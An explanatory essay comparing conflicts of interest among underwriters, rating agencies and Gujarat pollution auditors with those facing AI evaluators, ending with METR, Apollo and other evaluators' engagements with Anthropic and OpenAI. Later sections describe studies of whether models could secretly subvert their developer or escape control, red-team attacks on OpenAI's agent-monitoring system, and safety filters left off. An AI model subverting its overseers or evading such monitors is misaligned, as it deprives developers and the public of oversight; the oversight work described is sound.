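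In *Complex Securities and Underwriter Reputation* (2014), Griffin, Lowery and Saretto ask whether reputable banks produced better securities of this kind. According to Diao and colleagues, they argue that complex securities weakened the discipline that reputation had traditionally imposed on investment banks. In 2015, Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin found more direct evidence of false assurances. Reputable financial firms selling mortgages had given buyers contracts with false information about how much of their homes the borrowers owned. This was one of the facts investors most needed, because borrowers with little of their own money in a home are more likely to default.

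Griffin and colleagues' conclusion fits the basic condition for honesty. When a simple product fails, buyers can often work out whether the seller misled them. But when thousands of loans fail together in a housing crash, a careless bank can blame the crash. That lowers the exposure probability, so the risk of losing its valuable name does little to restrain the bank.

A much older case suggests that reputation can improve the quality of even opaque securities if individuals have enough to lose. In the 1760s, Dutch banking partnerships sold securities backed by mortgages on West Indian plantations. Abe de Jong, Tim Kooijmans and Peter Koudijs found that concern for reputation improved the quality of these securities, but only where the bankers' personal reputations were at risk.

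### What investors can sue for

American law also gives underwriters a reason to investigate that does not depend on their reputation. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought newly issued shares can sue the underwriters, the company and its directors, among others, if the registration statement (the official filing that includes the prospectus) contained an important false statement or left out an important fact. The investors do not have to show that anyone meant to deceive them.

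The company has almost no defence if the statement was false. An underwriter can avoid liability through the due-diligence defence, by showing that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document. For accounts certified by an auditor, it needs to show only that it had no reasonable grounds for doubt.

Suppose a bank sells a million shares at $20 and earns a 7 per cent fee, or $1.4 million. The prospectus does not mention that the company is losing its main customer, and the shares are worth $12 when investors sue. They could claim as much as $8 a share, or $8 million, almost six times the fee. The bank would owe less if it could show that something else, such as a general fall in the market, caused part of the loss.

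This damages claim is the liability *L* in the condition *b* ≤ *q*(*V* + *L*). If the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, even a bank with no future business to protect faces an expected loss of $800,000 from careless work. Investors struggle to tell an honest mistake from a careless one, which weakens reputation as a safeguard. The defence addresses this because a court can examine what the bank checked, so a careful bank can avoid paying when a company fails.

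However, Section 11 protects only people who bought the shares. A company whose bank sold its shares too cheaply cannot sue under it, and neither can the earlier shareholders who bore the cost of spinning. Investors usually sue after a large fall in the share price, so a false statement may go unpunished if the shares rise. Even when investors do sue, the bank may not bear the cost. Diao and colleagues mention that companies and auditors may agree to cover an underwriter's losses, and that bankers can take out personal insurance.

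It is hard to say whether the threat of lawsuits has made banks check more carefully. The law has applied to all ordinary public offerings since 1933, so there is no obvious group of similar banks outside it for comparison, and it was in force throughout the internet bubble. Researchers have looked for indirect signs, and one theory held that banks underprice shares to avoid lawsuits, since investors who have made money have nothing to sue over. Ritter dismisses this theory because the company gives up a dollar for at most a few cents' worth of protection. Underpricing in the United States is also not unusual by international standards, although investors sue much more readily there than in other countries. Ritter cites a study by Hao, who found no reliable relation between underpricing and the risk of a lawsuit for IPOs between 1996 and 2005.

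Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg found that underpricing was 8 per cent lower when a more informative prospectus showed that the bank and its lawyers had investigated more. This suggests that investors value checking, but not that the fear of lawsuits caused it. Companies that are easier to describe may also be easier to value.

### When partners stopped risking their own wealth

Diao and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of liability, because they compare partnerships that switched to limited liability with banks that did not. Investors could still sue a bank after it switched, but if the partners had been careful because they feared losing their own wealth, the bank's checking should have become worse.

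Diao and colleagues searched old news reports and identified 16 banks that made the change between 1970 and 2006, but only six had enough share sales before and after it to be useful. They compared each bank's clients in the four years before and the four years after with the clients of similarly busy banks that had not changed. The proportion of young companies in the switching banks' IPOs rose by 13 percentage points relative to the other banks, and that of technology companies rose by 11. Companies that issued bonds through the switching banks had credit ratings about one notch lower. The average first-day gain rose by 9.5 points, which is large given that the average across all the banks compared was about 17 per cent.

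Existing clients seem to have lost out. The share prices of 429 companies that had used the switching banks in the previous ten years fell by an average of 0.4 per cent around the announcement. Those that had sold shares through the bank saw a larger fall, about 0.7 per cent, and later invested 12 to 14 per cent less than comparable companies. They may have expected the bank to vouch for them less convincingly, or to give them less attention while it pursued riskier and more profitable clients.

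Diao and colleagues found that the banks took no less time over each sale and brought no more failing companies to market. They also looked at fees. A bank that investigates less provides a poorer service at lower cost, so its fees should fall. IPO fees stayed close to 7 per cent, as they nearly always do, but fees for later share sales rose for the first two years. One would expect that rise if the banks had taken on more difficult clients and were still investigating them.

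They also ran a placebo test on banks that were already limited-liability companies when they went public. Going public did not change the owners' personal liability, but it made their stakes much easier to sell. If bankers become careless once they can sell their stakes before their mistakes are discovered, the effect should have been stronger in these banks. But most of the results were indistinguishable from zero, and the few clear ones were in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Ease of selling therefore does not seem to have been the cause. Credit rating agencies may be different, since Diao and colleagues cite Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, who found that Moody's loosened its standards after it became a publicly traded company.

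The study has serious limits. Goldman Sachs provided a large share of the observations, and when Diao and colleagues left it out, some of the results were no longer statistically significant. They list the shift towards technology companies among the results that remained significant, but not the rise in underpricing. Goldman changed its legal form after heavy trading losses in 1994, and Loughran and Ritter found that underpricing was rising at prestigious banks throughout that decade. The comparison with similar banks should remove much of this trend, but perhaps not all.

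Even so, the findings complicate the argument that a certifier will check more carefully if it has more to lose. Personal liability seems to have affected which clients the banks accepted, with no detectable effect on how thoroughly they investigated them. Diao and colleagues warn that making bankers personally liable again could make it harder for small, fast-growing companies to raise money. A bank protecting its partners' savings has reason to turn away a risky company even if a careful investigation would show that it is honest. Heavy liability could likewise lead an AI evaluator to decline the models whose dangers are hardest to assess, where the public most needs an outside opinion.

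## Experiments and natural experiments on who pays the inspector

Companies and underwriters choose each other, so it is hard to tell whether a bank's conduct or its choice of clients explains how its share sales turned out. Researchers could avoid this problem by assigning inspectors at random. None of the underwriter studies could do that, but *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in India that assigned pollution auditors at random. Credit rating agencies provide weaker evidence, from times when their source of payment, competition or legal liability changed.

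### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to get an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Yet factories, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about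 $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system. Each of these factories had to accept an auditor the researchers chose at random, who received a flat fee of $900 from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

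Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked some of the factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare both groups' reports with independent measurements of the same pollutants at the same places. The studies of underwriters had no check on accuracy as direct as this.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Auditors put 73 per cent of their readings just below the limit, at between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent for the colleges. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Some very clean factories also seem to have received readings just below the limit, perhaps because inventing an ordinary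 result was cheaper than measuring a good one. Some of the false reporting may therefore have been laziness, like that of the German laboratory in Strausz's example, rather than a favour to the client.

Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still recorded 39 per cent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the colleges' checks.

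In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at factories that had not hired them than at factories that had. The result therefore cannot be explained by better auditors volunteering for the new system. Some psychologists have argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors changed their reports a great deal when their incentives changed, but they spent only about three days a year at each factory, and an embedded evaluator could form much closer ties to a client.

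### What honest reports changed

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

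The dirtiest factories made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the factory's electricity or water. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, the figure was under 10 per cent. A factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so it had little reason to clean up. Honest AI evaluations would have a similarly limited effect if nobody acted on the results.

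### Which of the changes mattered

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together and had too few factories to test them separately. They also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. If factories still chose their auditors, a lenient auditor would keep winning business despite the repeat checks. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the work, or take a side payment from the factory. Proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund would copy only one of these changes.

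The bonus started a year later, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group when the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, though something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat checks improved accuracy on their own. Auditors who had recently been through a repeat check at a factory under the old system became more accurate at other factories under that system.

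The higher fee probably did little by itself, because taking the measurements properly would have added about $520 to the cost of an audit and the average fee rose by only $420. It may still have made the checks more effective by giving auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

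In the basic condition for honesty, *b* ≤ *q*(*V* + *L*), random assignment reduced *b*, the gain from a false pass, because a lenient auditor could no longer expect the factory to hire it again. The repeat checks raised *q*, the probability of exposure. If an auditor falsifies the readings from ten visits and each has a one-in-five chance of being checked, the chance of at least one check is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single false report. Random checks therefore work best on an inspector with many clients. If an AI evaluator reviews only a few models a year, a regulator would do better to check all of its verdicts.

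Showing that an AI model is safe would be harder than checking a factory. The auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and standard procedures, so everyone knew how to get accurate results, and the main problem was getting auditors to report them. A second team could rerun an AI evaluator's tests to check whether it had invented or misreported the results. But if both teams lacked a test for some dangerous ability, their agreement would not show that the model was safe.

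Random assignment also needs enough inspectors to choose from. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but a few AI evaluators would keep meeting the same few developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning inspectors for longer than a year where they need time to learn about a client, as a financial auditor does. Longer assignments would suit embedded evaluators but would give them more time to become friendly with the people they inspect. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

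### What an auditor's good name was worth

*What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) used the experiment's repeat checks to measure the accuracy of 17 audit firms that factories had chosen for themselves. Fifteen of the 17 reported less pollution, on average, than the colleges found. The worst understated it by 1.5 standard deviations, while the best showed no clear bias. The head of the regulator said his organisation knew which auditors were good, and factories presumably knew too.

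Surprisingly, more accurate auditors seem to have earned slightly more in this market. An auditor more accurate than three-quarters of the others received about 12 per cent more per audit than one more accurate than only a quarter of them. With so few auditors, this difference could easily be chance. Factories with more accurate auditors also faced fewer costly penalties. The average chance of such a penalty was 23 per cent, and the same difference in accuracy was associated with a chance 5 percentage points lower. This held after the researchers adjusted for the pollution the regulator had previously found at each factory.

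Duflo and colleagues think that cleaner factories hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they were complying, while dirtier factories hired lenient ones. If so, a reputation for accuracy was valuable only to auditors who served the cleaner factories. Lenient auditors also kept their customers, as Cole and Cooley's argument about compulsory certificates would predict. AI developers could divide the same way if they were free to choose among approved evaluators. A strict evaluator might then prosper without affecting the developers that most needed strict evaluation.

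### When bond issuers started to pay

Rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began to charge the companies that issued bonds, around the time that cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. For the four years in between, the two largest agencies rated the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P.

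Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's ratings of the same bonds. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's. Moody's ratings served as a control for anything that affected all bonds, such as the state of the economy.

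The average rise was modest, at about a fifth of a rating category, and saved the typical issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if S&P was trying to please paying clients. The pattern is a bad sign for AI evaluators with few clients, since each client would matter a great deal to them.

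However, Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's ratings with Moody's rather than with what later happened to the bonds, so S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues for this interpretation. It reports that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, and predicted them earlier, relative to agencies paid by investors. The more favourable ratings also predicted higher future profits. The paper suggests this is because issuers share more private information with an agency they have hired.

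Being paid by their clients may therefore have made agencies better informed as well as more generous. AI evaluators face a similar trade-off if developers give more access to those they hire. In the earlier arithmetic, payment by the developer could raise *a*, the chance of detecting an unsafe model, while lowering *w*, the chance of reporting it. A law that guaranteed access would let evaluators learn as much without depending on the developer's money.

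More recent evidence is less favourable to having issuers pay for ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Another study covered a single agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The internal team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with issuers.

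Investors can also want inaccurate ratings. The regulations that Cole and Cooley criticised reward some investors for holding highly rated bonds, so these investors benefit when a risky, high-yield bond gets a good rating. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade such bonds. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports a study in which participants issued ratings for investors who paid for them. Their ratings favoured the client's investment position, but less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice. The results are preliminary, and such a study cannot reproduce the fear of losing a real client, but they suggest that an evaluator paid by governments or insurers would need protection from them too.

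### When a third agency arrived

Moody's and S&P dominated American corporate bond ratings until Fitch, a much smaller agency, expanded through mergers from the late 1990s. In the typical industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used this variation to test whether Moody's and S&P rated companies differently where Fitch had become a stronger rival.

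Where Fitch's share was higher, the two older agencies gave more favourable ratings. When Fitch's share rose by a typical amount, between one in nine and one in five companies were rated one step higher, such as A instead of A−. The rise in ratings was larger for companies with a lot of debt, which depend most on their ratings. Ratings also became a poorer guide to the interest rates investors demanded.

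Becker and Milbourn also tested the ratings against defaults. Companies rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated "investment grade" when Fitch had a small share of the market, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was large. Ratings were still less informative when Fitch's share was large after the researchers accounted for the companies' finances, though the sample contained fewer than 200 defaults.

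Issuers could not have caused this by hiding bad ratings, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition reduced the future profits that the older agencies stood to lose. This fits Strausz's model, in which sharing a market makes honesty harder to sustain.

But Fitch did not enter industries at random. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that Fitch had grown faster where borrowing was booming or defaults were hard to predict, and they got similar results when they predicted its growth from its 1995 market share. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* because an unmeasured feature of an industry could still affect both Fitch's share and the ratings. The effect of competition may also depend on the rival. *Does competition improve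 sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of governments' credit ratings from 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

Fitch's arrival is a difficult case for the argument that AI models should have several evaluators, because Fitch often rated the same bonds as its rivals and yet did not keep them honest. One reason may be that a disagreement did not show which agency was wrong. Agencies first rate many bonds ten or even twenty years before the debt falls due, and few issuers default. The colleges in Gujarat could contradict an auditor within days and did not depend on the factories for business, whereas Fitch wanted fees from the same issuers as its rivals.

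Competition has had better results elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn cite research showing that it improved the work of share analysts, who make short-term forecasts and are not paid by the companies they study. Ratings of insurance companies also became more informative when a second agency entered the market. AI evaluators are closer to bond raters in how long their mistakes can stay hidden. A second evaluator would be most useful if it did not depend on the developer for business and could repeat the first one's tests.

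### When liability made agencies cautious

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people blamed rating agencies for giving high ratings to mortgage securities that then failed. The agencies had usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions, which the US Constitution protects as free speech. To win, an investor had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate. The Dodd–Frank Act of July 2010 let investors sue if an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation, and made it easier for the SEC to punish agencies.

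Another part of the act made agencies liable under Section 11, as underwriters already were. The agencies then refused to let issuers include ratings in their offering documents. The market for securities backed by loans froze, and the SEC suspended the requirement to disclose ratings in the offering documents for those securities.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, studied corporate bonds from 2006 to 2012. Ratings fell after the act, and the odds that a bond was rated below investment grade rose by 19 per cent, after allowing for changes in the companies and the economy. The average fall in a bond's price after a downgrade shrank from 1.02 to 0.65 per cent, and the fall in the company's share price from 2.5 to 1.2 per cent. If the agencies had lowered ratings because they were investigating more carefully, investors should have taken downgrades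 more seriously, and prices should have fallen further.

Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to one-sided penalties. An agency risks a lawsuit if it gives a good rating to a company that defaults, but nobody is likely to sue if it gives a poor rating to a company that survives. Suppose the first mistake costs the agency 19 times as much as the second. It should give a good rating only when it thinks the chance of default is below 5 per cent. If a new law doubles the cost of the first mistake, the threshold drops to about 2.6 per cent. Companies between the two thresholds lose their good ratings even though the agency has learned nothing new about them.

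The study also reports that the odds of a false warning rose by 84 per cent. It counts a warning as false whenever a bond rated below investment grade does not default within a year. Most such bonds do not default that soon, even when the rating is sensible, so lower ratings produce more "false" warnings almost automatically. The smaller price reactions are more persuasive, but the act applied to all the agencies at once, so the researchers had to compare ratings before and after it, during the recovery from a financial crisis. They found stronger effects in industries where Fitch had a small share, which they expected because Moody's and S&P had more future profit to protect there.

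Not all ratings became harsher. *The Impact of Dodd-Frank on Credit Ratings and Bond Yields* (2018) found that S&P's ratings of American state governments were higher and more stable after the act. But where agencies did become more cautious, their caution may have harmed companies. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that companies with low ratings, for which a further downgrade would be very expensive, cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies.

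An AI evaluator liable only for false passes would have a similar reason to issue too many warnings. If a model it had called dangerous did no harm, the evaluator could say that the developer's safeguards had worked or that the danger had not yet appeared. Readers might then ignore its warnings, including the justified ones. The bonus in Gujarat rewarded auditors for matching a second measurement, so they had no reason to exaggerate a factory's pollution. An AI evaluator could earn a similar bonus for results that another team can reproduce, but not yet for its overall judgment that a model is safe.

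## The record of AI evaluators up to late 2026

AI evaluators have only a short public record, whereas economists could compare thousands of share sales. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or parts of them, in about a year from October 2025. It also lists two pre-release model evaluations and two exercises in which staff attacked a developer's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR published two larger assessments as well, one covering four developers and the other only Anthropic. To interpret most of this work, a reader needs to know what the developer let METR see and publish. Those terms are clearest for two engagements that became public in November 2026.

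### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal figures on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

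In mid-October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models for its assessment.

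METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clearly defined goal. The main public evidence is an index that combines results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

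METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. It called this judgment substantially uncertain, but was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. On a simple reading, the 80 per cent figure implies that Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

If METR has overestimated the pace of improvement, people will probably find out within a year or two, because Anthropic will release more models and outsiders will test them. A mistake in the 80 per cent figure would be much harder to detect, because nobody can rerun the year at Anthropic without AI, and few people outside the company have seen the data.

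METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports that no outsider could have noticed. In the public report that August, Anthropic said AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was more hesitant in the private version, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

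It is harder to say whether METR's main finding, an estimate of rapid acceleration, was unwelcome to Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI and that the industry should slow down, so an outside estimate of this kind supported his case. But the estimate also made it more plausible that Anthropic had crossed its own early-warning threshold. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which is a modest reason to think they followed the evidence.

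### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic did not need METR's agreement to make the redactions, which removed most of the key evidence. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the published argument is only the part it was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. He may be right, though METR found much of the hidden evidence ambiguous.

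In METR's earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, by contrast, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but the difference makes sense. The pilot examined whether AI agents might escape a company's control, while the November assessment examined how Anthropic was making progress so quickly, which its competitors would like to know.

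Anthropic's concern about leaks is reasonable, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

METR admitted that the redactions forced the public to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also said criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Access is therefore at least partly included in *b*, the gain from pleasing the client in the basic condition for honesty. METR criticised the redactions anyway. Congress could check METR's reading without publishing the secrets by demanding the full evidence, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for it.

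A developer can also prevent a finding by narrowing the assessment before the evaluator reaches one, which may not leave a visible gap as a redaction does. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so Anthropic was not suppressing a result, but a company usually knows roughly what such a check will find. METR could disclose the change because it had agreed to the original plan. If the company had refused the check at the start, it might never have come up.

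METR also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. A job offer can work as a side payment even if nobody intends it to, and developers are likely to want a good evaluator's skills. METR's disclosure compares well with the history of spinning, which the public learned about largely because investigators obtained the banks' records. But disclosure of this kind cannot cover an evaluator who hopes to join the developer next year and hasn't told anyone.

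### OpenAI's pilot with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. OpenAI gives each assessor the access it thinks the task needs. This can include source code, training data, monitoring systems, conversations with engineers, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The first assessments cover models during training and internal use. Apollo had complained that testing before release usually misses these stages.

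Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether a model could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice. Apollo has divided this into four claims:

1. Training did not give models a reason to subvert their developer.
2. Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

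The third claim is easier to refute than the first, because one record of a model sabotaging its overseers would disprove it. A single document probably couldn't disprove the first, since training involves too many rewards for anyone to inspect them all. If Apollo accepts all four claims, readers will have to rely more on trust for the first than for the third.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms give Apollo some protection, but a finding will often be both confidential and unfavourable. A weakness in OpenAI's monitoring, for instance, would be embarrassing to the company and useful to an attacker.

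Under a second rule, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell its assessors unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but readers might never learn what the engineer had said. The rule has a good purpose, because employees can be mistaken. But it also gives the company a say over the testimony most likely to embarrass it, and an engineer who expects the company to see the request may say less.

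METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR chooses what to search for and which experiments to run, within agreed limits. It has also provisionally agreed to attack OpenAI's monitoring system again, after an earlier exercise revealed weaknesses in it.

Goodfire will instead help OpenAI monitor and correct training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it learns along the way. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it doesn't certify their safety to the public, because Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI.

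The main complaint about the pilot is that it falls short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to embed evaluators with employee-like access. OpenAI now offers "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, only for chosen tasks. The company presents the pilot as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz accepts that it plausibly does. He also considers the four partners credible and is glad OpenAI agreed to any of this voluntarily. But to him the company seems to be retreating from Altman's pledge, and he reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

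An evaluator with six people and four months can investigate four claims much more thoroughly than it can investigate a whole company, but problems that nobody thought to include in such a narrow task go unexamined. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an example. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations. The public learned of this from Anthropic's own risk report in August. METR was not at fault, because its published reviews of Anthropic dealt with sabotage, misalignment and automated research. An evaluator free to explore the company's systems might have noticed the gap sooner, but might equally have missed it, as Anthropic's staff apparently did for eleven months.

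### Who pays the evaluators

Most of these evaluators do not live on fees from the developers they assess, as underwriters and rating agencies do. They have other ties.

| Evaluator | Money and resources | Other ties to developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | About $71 million in commitments raised in six months of 2026; free access and tokens from developers | Friendships between staff; shared offices; one declined job offer |
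| Transluce | Donations, including 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees; computing costs covered by OpenAI | Works inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Investors, including Anthropic | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
| Accenture | Payment from Anthropic | Anthropic's largest customer for its coding tool |

METR's policy is to take no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and tokens, the units developers use to measure and charge for model use. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The money it raised in 2026 makes it easier to offend a developer, because its salaries don't depend on any of them. But METR would have little to evaluate if every developer denied it access.

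Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but 38 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from individual donations by people who worked at Anthropic or OpenAI. Many people at both companies worry about AI and want someone to check their employer's work. Donors with these concerns might give more to a strict evaluator. But employees often own shares in their company, so their wealth, and perhaps their future donations, depend on how well it does. The larger group of donors works for Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. If their money influenced Transluce, it could make its evaluation of OpenAI harsher, and a false alarm would mislead the public, as false reassurance would.

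Anthropic owns a stake in Goodfire, which is now helping OpenAI. OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways, which is some evidence that its owners want more than a quick sale. But the possibility of such a sale matters more than any normal fee. An evaluator that accepts no payment for its verdicts could still hope that a developer will buy it, and developers have plenty of money to do so.

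Accenture, a consulting company, comes closest to the arrangement that the rating agencies made notorious, in which the company being evaluated pays the evaluator. In September Anthropic chose it to test models and safeguards and to assess alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will fund Accenture's evaluation directly. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither was available yet.

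Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Evaluation fees should tempt Accenture less because a company of its size doesn't depend on them, but the rest of its business with Anthropic could be worth more than those fees. If Accenture builds its services around Claude, a damaging verdict on Claude could also upset its own customers. But Accenture relies on its reputation to win business from companies and governments in many industries, so it could lose far more than a small evaluator if it were found to have passed an unsafe model. Strausz's argument about auditors and consulting applies here. Accenture's other income makes it more honest if the public can take that income away, but has the opposite effect if Anthropic controls it.

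### Friends, shared offices and the power to say no

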